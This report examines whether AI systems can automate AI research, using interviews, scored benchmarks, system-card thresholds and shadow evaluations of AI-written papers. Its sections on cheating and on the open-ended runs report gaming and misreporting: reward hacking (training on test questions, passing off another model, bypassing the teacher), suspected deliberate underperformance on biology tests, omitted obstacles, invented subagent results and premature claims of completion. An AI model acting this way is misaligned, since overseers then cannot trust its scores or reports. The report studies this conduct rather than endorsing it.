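The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that responsible sceptics accept the rapid progress of AI and don't assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never replicate. He thinks their best arguments support at most the claim that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, for example because self-improvement will be slower or superintelligence more uneven than the believers expect. He knows of no conclusive argument even for that claim, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the believers may be right.

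Williams's limit seems about right for the argument above. The two premises give reason to expect a delay. They support a lasting gap between AI workers and leading researchers only if those researchers' advantage comes from judgement that training cannot supply. They give almost no support to the claim that AI workers will never match human researchers, because humans also learn judgement from a few slow, unclear results.

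### How AI researchers divide

The best recent evidence on what researchers think comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

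Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path as AI 2027, in which AI systems master programming and then gradually take over research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. This group included optimists, so sceptics are not the only ones who hold the first premise. Two people thought AI would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn the typical case.

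Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two people clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, so not all sixteen interviews should count as support for the sceptical thesis. The most common constraint, raised in eleven interviews, was a shortage of compute, which is not evidence about how good AI workers are.

Opinion also depended on where people worked. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often named major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. The more sceptical participants said that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. A researcher at a frontier company thought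 that academics avoid talking about an intelligence explosion for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said that academics who raise it risk ridicule.

We cannot use the counts from Field and colleagues to estimate what share of AI researchers hold each view, because the sample was not random. Seven participants came from a search of the literature on automating AI research and self-improvement, and ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the study's charts. The interviews also took place before most of the progress of 2026.

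Such views can date quickly, as an earlier set of interviews shows. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what AI would automate over the next five years. Two predicted that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language, and that these agents could do half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One of the eight gave a productivity gain of 20 to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper bound. Six doubted that AI would soon manage the sample tasks Owen showed them, such as replacing one component of a language model and retraining it. Two years later, the most optimistic pair look closest to the truth. But all eight expected engineering to drive automation, as the second premise would also lead us to expect.

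### The record of past doubts

A former researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that staff there remember the objections people raised two and four years earlier, and that those objections "just turned out to be false". Many proponents argue that sceptics' doubts about AI research deserve little weight because sceptics were wrong when they said AI would not master coding or mathematics.

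In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would become more intelligent. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would do well enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 held up surprisingly well. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams says others have independently verified the proof.

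This has changed some people's minds, including Patel's. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. This year, he says, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award.

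This record should make us distrust any confident claim that AI will be unable to do a particular task. It also weakens the second premise a little. A mathematician looking for a proof makes many choices that nobody grades, such as which approach to pursue and when to abandon it, and only the finished proof is easy to check. Yet AI systems seem to have become good at many of those choices. So they may be able to learn at least some of the judgement a long project requires from just a reliable check at the end.

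It is much weaker evidence that AI workers will soon match AI researchers. People can specify and grade success more easily in mathematics and coding than in most other fields, so if the sceptics are right, progress should be fastest there. Mathematicians had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a worthwhile problem long before Claude worked on it. Even METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, is about "well-specified tasks".

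Neither side's predictions about coding have fully held up. According to Narayanan, many people expected a year earlier that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, though it is not clear that users are better off. The sceptics were wrong about whether AI could write the code, and the enthusiasts have so far been wrong about what this would do to engineers' jobs. The enthusiasts could still turn out to be right, since a year is a short time for an industry to adjust, but academics in the interview study traced their scepticism to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

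The comparison with mathematics therefore depends on whether AI research has anything like a finished proof, a result that companies can easily check and trust. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who says that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that models can't game. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text kept out of its training, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He also cites a study he funded, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and artificial examples. Machine learning researchers can do both without being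 experts in anything else.

This is a serious reply to Lambert, who thinks that AI will not find data work easy. The near-copy filter is the kind of improvement Patel means, and a program can measure its effect. But that project also used loss on text kept out of training as its measure, and the results were wrong until the researcher noticed the contaminated documents. Wu's objection seems strongest in cases like this, where someone has to notice that a trusted measure has failed.

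The two sides still disagree about what a high score on an automatically graded task is evidence of, and how well AI workers handle open-ended research, which has no such score. They also disagree about whether AI systems can learn to choose worthwhile research directions, and whether the research labour that AI already supplies is speeding up AI progress.

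## How AI systems perform on research tasks with an automatic score

Most of the evidence that AI workers are good at research comes from scored tasks, in which a program grades the result against a fixed measure. These tasks cover different subjects but have the same parts. The AI worker gets a working program, such as a script that trains a small language model in an hour, and a measure to improve, such as the number of minutes the script needs to reach a certain accuracy. It also gets rules, such as leaving the test data alone, and a budget of time, compute or money. Each task has a human baseline for comparison. The worker edits the program, runs it, checks the score and tries again, sometimes thousands of times.

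The near-copy filter would make a good scored task, with a slow, simple filter as the starting program and the researcher's own version as the baseline. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write that automatic grading makes tests objective, repeatable and cheap to run in large numbers, but limits them to work whose success people can reduce to measures chosen in advance.

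Whether AI systems outperform people can depend on how much time they are given. RE-Bench, METR's early comparison of AI systems with 61 experts, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows this effect. METR gave the starting program a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. The experts gained more from extra time than the AI systems did. With two hours for each task, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the AI systems.

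### Training small models faster

The best-known contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), until its loss on text it was not trained on falls to 3.28. The fastest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins. The original script took 45 minutes. By 2025 volunteers had cut this to under three minutes by changing the network design, the data handling and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text).

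AI systems did poorly on these tasks as recently as 2025. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave them one record-holding script at a time and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. The systems struggled even with detailed hints. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues listed an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which AI agents ran a large automated search over NanoGPT training configurations and beat the human baseline. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by the AI researcher Tian Yuandong, also claims record results on the speedrun and two other tests, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*.

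Both results come from companies describing their own systems. The AI workers also started with years of published human records, so they could beat the latest one without reinventing the earlier ideas. But human entrants have the same advantage, and the progress since 2025 is hard to dismiss.

Anthropic has a similar test, in which a model must speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

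The 52× speedup is relative to the starting program in the test. Machine Heart's summary, that Claude "can accelerate training code by about 52×", could suggest that Anthropic's own training runs became 52 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers have spent years optimising their training code, so it must have far less room for improvement than the starting program. We also can't convert 52× into hours of human work, because going from 4× to 8× might take a person another day, or twenty minutes with one good idea. It is safer to conclude that within a year Claude went from doing slightly less than a day's worth of optimisation to doing much more.

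### Improving a model's abilities

PostTrainBench requires a wider range of decisions. An AI worker gets a small language model that has had only its initial training, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests (Rank et al., 2026). The tests cover mathematics, coding, science questions and other subjects. The worker can search the web, and must decide for itself what data to collect and how to train the model on it.

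The best worker in the published comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same small models averaged 51.1%. The AI workers sometimes won on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had to make its version useful for many purposes, while the AI worker only had to improve the score on one test. These results fit quite well with Lambert's claim that the hard part of post-training is improving one ability without damaging others. The developers also used far more than the AI workers' budget of ten hours on one chip, so their higher average doesn't show that a person with the same budget would have beaten the AI workers.

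The strongest result on a problem that researchers themselves care about comes from Wen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, whose answers are often wrong. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

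PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

Here P is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher, P_weak is the teacher's performance, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The copies worked about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the AI workers had about seven times as many hours, which makes the result less impressive as a comparison of skill. A company deciding whom to employ would care more about the price.

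When every copy started from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress, so Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, fairly vague starting direction. Their convergence supports Lambert's worry about copies, though one sentence of guidance for each seems to have been an easy remedy.

In an August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI workers mitigated ten failures in how models behave. For seven of these, the study compared their work with ideas from 28 people. A comparison with 28 people depends less on who happened to take part than a comparison with two. Still, mitigating a known failure is only part of alignment research, since someone also has to discover the failure and find a way to measure it.

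### OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI uses results on scored tasks to make formal judgements about risk. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. None of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reached the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, places GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the other new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has deployed externally at this level, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

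In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained speedup that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

To reach High under this definition, a model needs to be a very good engineer for the researchers who decide what to study, but it doesn't need to match them. Many sceptics, including Lambert, would accept that AI systems are already about as useful as such an engineer.

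The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's descriptions of five tests on his Substack, thezvi. OpenAI divides them into two stages.

| Test | Stage | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
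| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already-trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on data from a machine learning competition, for ranking against reference solutions |

Mowshowitz calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump and thinks it shows how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. He also complains that OpenAI is not curious enough about scores that fell. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with the impressions of people who use the model inside the company.

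Four of the five tests ask the model to improve a result that a program can measure. The exception is the debugging test, which asks the model to diagnose a failed experiment. Researchers do this in their own work, and it often takes judgement. Chan and colleagues reported that GPT-6 still failed some problems of this sort. But the model in the test is told that the experiment has failed, while the researcher in the near-copies project had a plausible negative result and no warning that anything was wrong with it.

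Astra and Sol may be close in ability despite their different ratings, since any threshold will sometimes separate models that are nearly equal. thezvi notes only a very small gap between them on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one general score, despite substantial differences on other tests.

### Mathematics

Automatic grading works very well in mathematics. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small, trusted program then checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, however strange its author's methods were, provided that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. The most striking case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November, and Mowshowitz mentions on thezvi that it is claimed to exist in Lean. AI systems can therefore now produce work of the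 highest value in a field where a program checks the result. Scored AI research tasks are less favourable because, while mathematicians want a valid proof of an important theorem for its own sake, nobody has any use for a GPT-2-size model that trains in two minutes. People want to use the speedrun's methods on other models, and its score doesn't measure how well they would work there.

### Cheating on the test

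A high score is poor evidence if the worker got it by reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. On PostTrainBench, some AI workers trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that its developer had already post-trained and submitted it as their own. In the weak-to-strong study, one worker noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher. On a coding problem, another ran the programs against the tests to see which were correct. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these attempts.

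An evaluator who catches cheating must still decide how to count it. METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and called its figures not robust. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and it succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The 50% time horizon would then be shorter than these tasks by the first method and longer by the other two.

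None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work that nobody could use. Counting them as failures could understate its skill, since it might have solved some tasks if the shortcut had not existed. Leaving them out makes sense only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it would probably cheat more on tasks it can't do.

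Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who suspects that the newer model may have deliberately done badly on some tests of biological knowledge. If he is right, scores can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This seems more worrying for research, because a person who reads that an experiment went smoothly has less reason to check it.

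But reward hacking can't account for all the gains. Anyone can time a training script again on another machine, and a faster script that still reaches the required accuracy is a real improvement. Reward hacking does make results harder to trust as tasks get longer and offer more ways to cheat, since a developer who runs thousands of attempts with a new model can't read them all.

### Choosing the measure

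Even a score obtained honestly doesn't measure the work that people did before the test began. For the NanoGPT speedrun, someone chose training time as the quantity to reduce and set the target loss at 3.28. For the weak-to-strong study, earlier researchers had defined the problem and the PGR, and Wen and colleagues chose the models and the data. Kirgis and colleagues argue that AI agents can't develop a good set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by raising a score step by step. Their shadow evaluations give this some support, since the AI workers did all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions.

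Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also describes creating tests to measure results as a regular step of AI research, but a scored task usually gives the AI worker a finished test. According to OpenAI's data on how its researchers used coding agents up to August 2026, the agents contributed to implementation and experiments but still rarely did high-level planning. That could be because the agents are bad at planning, or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

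Scored tasks still require some research taste. A PostTrainBench worker has ten hours and must guess which dataset is worth trying first, and the best ideas in the weak-to-strong study were not in the instructions. However, the score shows within hours whether the worker chose well, and the worker never has to check whether the score itself is misleading.

### From small models to large ones

Almost all scored tasks use small models, because an AI worker can't make hundreds of attempts if each costs millions of dollars. An improvement found on a small model can fail to carry over to the larger models that companies sell and care about. The worker may have tuned a setting, such as the size of each training step, to suit a three-minute run. It may have written code that is fast only on one kind of chip. Or, after thousands of attempts, it may have picked the change that scored best on one test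 set, so that part of the gain is luck.

Wen and colleagues tested whether their AI workers' best method transferred to new problems. It transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well to coding, with 0.47, which was still twice the human result on the original task. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. This is not strong evidence that such gains can't transfer, because they tried only one method and it may have needed more adjustment. But this test was the closest in the study to what a company would want from an AI worker, and it did not show the large advantage over people found on the original task.

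Karpathy's autoresearch gave a more encouraging result. It tests each change to a small model's training code in a five-minute run. In about two days, an AI agent tried roughly 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Karpathy reports that these also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and that together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Doubling the number of layers is only a modest increase in size, since the models that companies sell are thousands of times larger.

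The best example of an improvement found on a small model carrying over to much larger ones came from human researchers. Keller Jordan and other contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun developed an optimiser called Muon in 2024. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that, with two modifications, it was about twice as efficient as the standard optimiser on much larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a further modified version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. So a contest on a tiny model can produce something valuable for frontier models. But other researchers had to pick Muon from among the many tricks in the record scripts and fix the problems that appeared at each larger scale, and the speedrun doesn't score either kind of work.

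### When the measure is the goal

Proponents can reply that more of frontier research consists of improving a known measure than sceptics assume. AI companies spend enormous sums to make training faster, answers cheaper and chips less idle, and it takes little research taste to see that these goals are worthwhile. In such work the score is often the goal itself, and the AI worker can be tested on the real system, so there is little need to ask whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

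Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supports the reply. In this system, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test selects the best. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. Kirgis and colleagues cite a broader example from July 2026, when OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train the smaller model Luna and saved researchers several weeks. They add that the model's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution, which makes it hard to judge how much Sol did without help.

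The Gemini result also shows the limits of the reply. Making that calculation 23% faster reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the calculation took up about a twentieth of it. To speed up training much more, AI workers would have to improve most of the other calculations too, or find a design that doesn't need them. They may well improve the other calculations, since each is another scored task. Finding such a design is closer to the kind of idea that Clark considers rare and that Lambert doubts AI systems will have.

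The reply therefore succeeds for a large and valuable part of AI research, probably including most efficiency work. There, high scores are good evidence that AI workers can contribute as much as skilled engineers, and perhaps more. High scores are much weaker evidence about research where the measure is only a proxy for the real goal, as loss is for usefulness.

A company could test whether gains on automatically scored tasks carry over from small models to large ones. It could take twenty improvements that AI workers found on tasks like the speedrun, and twenty that its own researchers found on the same tasks with the same compute. Testers who didn't know which group had found each improvement would try it on a model a hundred times larger and measure abilities that neither group had been trying to improve. The test needs the researchers' improvements for comparison because many small-scale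 gains found by people also disappear in larger models. If the AI workers' improvements kept as much of their original benefit as the researchers' did, a higher score on these tasks would be evidence of more valuable research. If most of the researchers' improvements still worked and most of the AI workers' did not, the sceptics would be right to discount the scores.

The experiment needn't be very expensive. A NanoGPT run costs about a dollar in chip rental. Training a model a hundred times larger on a hundred times as much text takes about ten thousand times the compute, so each trial would cost roughly $10,000 and all forty trials about $400,000.

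## How AI systems perform on open-ended research questions

People have to grade open-ended research because, although a program can time a training script, it can't tell whether a research paper has answered its question. The first such evaluations used the anonymous reviewers who already decide which papers AI conferences accept.

### AI-written papers under peer review

Papers by two AI systems passed peer review in 2025, according to Kirgis and colleagues. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, runs experiments and writes them up. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main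 proceedings. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer the reviewers.

An acceptance is weaker evidence of a system's research ability than it seems, partly because developers don't have to report rejections. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. For AI Scientist-v2, we do know that three papers were submitted and one was accepted, but one success in three at a workshop is limited evidence.

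Acceptance also depends heavily on who reviews the paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Reviewers often have only a few hours for each paper and little experience with its exact subject, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to check every line. Kirgis and colleagues expect the growing number of AI-written submissions to make these problems worse.

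### Grading by the original authors

In a 2026 shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI workers the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Because the papers weren't public, the AI workers couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The researchers who wrote each paper, who knew its question best, then reviewed the AI worker's result as they would any submission.

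One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. Extra training can make a model more cheerful, for example, by changing its weights. The difference between the old and new weights works as a direction towards cheerfulness. The AI worker had to find out whether researchers can break personas down into such directions, measure them and combine them. It also had to test whether the directions affect any behaviour that the AI worker hadn't trained for.

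The other question, from Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto and his colleagues, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The AI worker had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data, because users often don't have them in time. It also had to use something particular to this kind of model.

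Both AI workers ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for renting chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could give jobs to subagents, which are AI systems working under its direction. It could also have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and by three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

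The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The AI workers' papers scored low for clarity even after being rewritten. Kirgis and colleagues had asked the AI workers for the rewrites because they found the first versions inscrutable. The personas paper still had no charts of its results in the main text, whereas the original authors' paper had 15 figures. Both of the AI workers' papers also ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects papers longer than nine pages without review.

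The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way, which may have affected the scores. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that the AI worker "misses the point of our paper", a comment he would have left out of a real review. A reaction like that could well lower the score of an AI worker with a good but different idea.

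But the main criticisms depend little on the reviewers' tastes, because anyone who knows the field could check them. The AI worker on the personas question measured each trait by counting words typical of that trait, after training the model on text full of such words. Africa pointed out that this could make the model look more controllable than it was. Nguyen found that the only successful method in the TabPFN paper was either identical to one published method or part of another. The method beat two leading methods on artificial data, but its accuracy fell sharply on real data, where the paper did not compare it with them.

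### The personas run

The AI worker on the personas question began with hypotheses that Africa thought were reasonable and that resembled his own team's first ones. It planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods before settling on one. But after the first gave some encouraging results, it stopped exploring five hours in, without properly trying the other two.

At this stage, the AI system aimed to show that the trait directions carry over to behaviour outside the training, which was the most interesting part of the question. A test within the first ten hours showed no such effect, so the system dropped the claim.

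The test seems to have been too weak to justify this. The AI worker had trained its models on small sets of examples it wrote itself or generated with a model. Africa thought these training sets were largely why it failed to produce the harmful behaviours it was looking for, which are difficult to produce even in good conditions. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment with a 5% rate of false alarms finds nothing. If the experiment would detect a real effect 90% of the time, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls to about 10%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 42%. After a test that weak, a researcher would normally design a better one.

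Instead, the AI worker used its compute to confirm the negative result on Qwen models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and on a Llama 3 model. This made it less likely that the result was peculiar to one model, but it didn't show whether better training examples would have worked.

The review subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10. The AI worker then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. One compared the weight directions with activation steering, a rival method that changes a model's internal signals while it is running. When both methods had the same training budget, the paper's main claim no longer held. Many human researchers would have been slower to run a comparison that could undermine their own paper.

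Near the end of the original 120 hours, the AI worker reported that it had finished, although its own review still rated the paper below a weak accept. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours. It used nine of them to test a new method on three chips. The method clearly failed, and the worker recorded the failure and stopped. This was its boldest attempt since its first hypothesis more than four days earlier.

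The agents left most of their budget unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 in this run and $1,235 in the other.

In the TabPFN run, the AI worker tried six ways to build an alarm from the model's internal signals and rejected all six within fourteen hours. Nguyen knew from his own work that these signals don't help, so the AI worker was probably right about each one. It then concluded that no internal signal could help and wrote a paper saying so, although it had more than 100 hours left to try others. Nguyen called the conclusion "a huge leap".

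### Five failure modes

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the AI workers' logs and identified five failure modes: poor judgement about the standard for publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, ineffective backtracking, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift.

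Both AI workers showed poor judgement most clearly in their choice of data, drawing broad conclusions from hand-picked or artificial examples. They also had trouble telling fatal criticisms from trivial ones. Their own review subagents complained of "hand-picked" traits and of conclusions based on only six statistics, much as the human reviewers later did, but the AI workers gave these complaints about the same weight as the many minor ones. When the outside reviewing tools disagreed, both AI workers put too much trust in the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

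When their data were too weak, the AI workers mostly scaled back their claims, whereas a human researcher could look for better data or find another way to ask the question. They added caveats until the paper was accurate, even if it then said little. Africa saw the hypotheses become "narrower and less interesting" as the AI worker discarded one after another. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, though some of their coauthors prefer to call it faulty reasoning or a fixation on the first approach.

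A researcher can decide that an approach has failed and start again, even without a new idea. Both AI workers repeated experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its project, even though its own review subagent never recommended acceptance. They constantly used subagents for other jobs, but rarely gave the question to a new one that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

The evaluation may have encouraged some of this behaviour, because it required a paper and gave the AI workers no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. A human researcher in that position might also write up a negative result. But the two AI workers still had good reason to try for a better paper, and plenty of time and money left to do so.

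Other evaluations also show poor awareness of resources. The published results for GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench include a note that someone had to tell the model to continue each time it stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so don't realise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If they can work that fast, six days is a very long time for an AI worker, and comparing it with the months that the original authors spent is fairer than it looks.

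The AI workers gradually stopped following their instructions, a problem called instruction drift. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. Each had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, and only one worker used it. A likely cause is that a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold has to keep shortening the record of earlier work, and some of the rules get lost.

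The first three failures matter most for the sceptical thesis because they are quite close to the hard-to-grade decisions that sceptics have in mind. They also overlap, and one underlying weakness could explain all three. The other two look easier to fix. A scaffold could count the pages of every draft, or prevent an AI worker from stopping while it has money left.

### Engineering without help

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, no AI worker got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about specific failures beforehand had expected this. The AI workers rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of hours of chip time, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the AI worker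 found the cause and fixed it. The only technical problem that people had to solve was a bug in OpenClaw.

Seven of the eleven collaborators expected the AI workers to select results that suited their claims, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. They noticed that the AI workers usually began with attractive claims and then gave them up. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, but each time the AI worker in charge caught the error before the final draft. When a late experiment in the TabPFN run seemed to reverse the paper's main conclusion, the AI worker checked the statistics and found a mistake.

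The researcher in the near-copies project did that kind of checking, among other things, when she refused to accept a disappointing score. But the AI worker in the TabPFN run was checking a result that contradicted what it already believed, and neither AI worker was as suspicious of the early null results on which it built its paper.

Both reviewers praised the literature reviews and found something of interest in each paper. One such finding, from the personas run, was that a model can pick up the *style* of a misbehaving model without misbehaving more generally. Africa thought this significant because earlier work had shown that training on a narrow set of harmful answers can make a model misbehave much more widely. Someone who gave such a project to an AI worker would get back a failed paper, a few useful observations and a lot of working code.

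### A second scaffold and a second model

A bug in OpenClaw may have held the AI workers back. It made sessions crash, and each time the scaffold had to restart the AI worker with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered, because the two papers were about equally poor. But the run with more restarts got the lower score, and two runs are too few to rule out a connection.

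A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology raised a broader version of this objection, that keeping to a long-term goal, budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. If so, a better scaffold could remove some of the failures without any change to the model.

After two pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, and asked it to rewrite the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the AI workers made in their research, and the changes didn't solve the main problems. Letting Opus 4.8 reason more did help. The pilot runs, which had its extended reasoning switched off, produced papers too poor to send to the authors.

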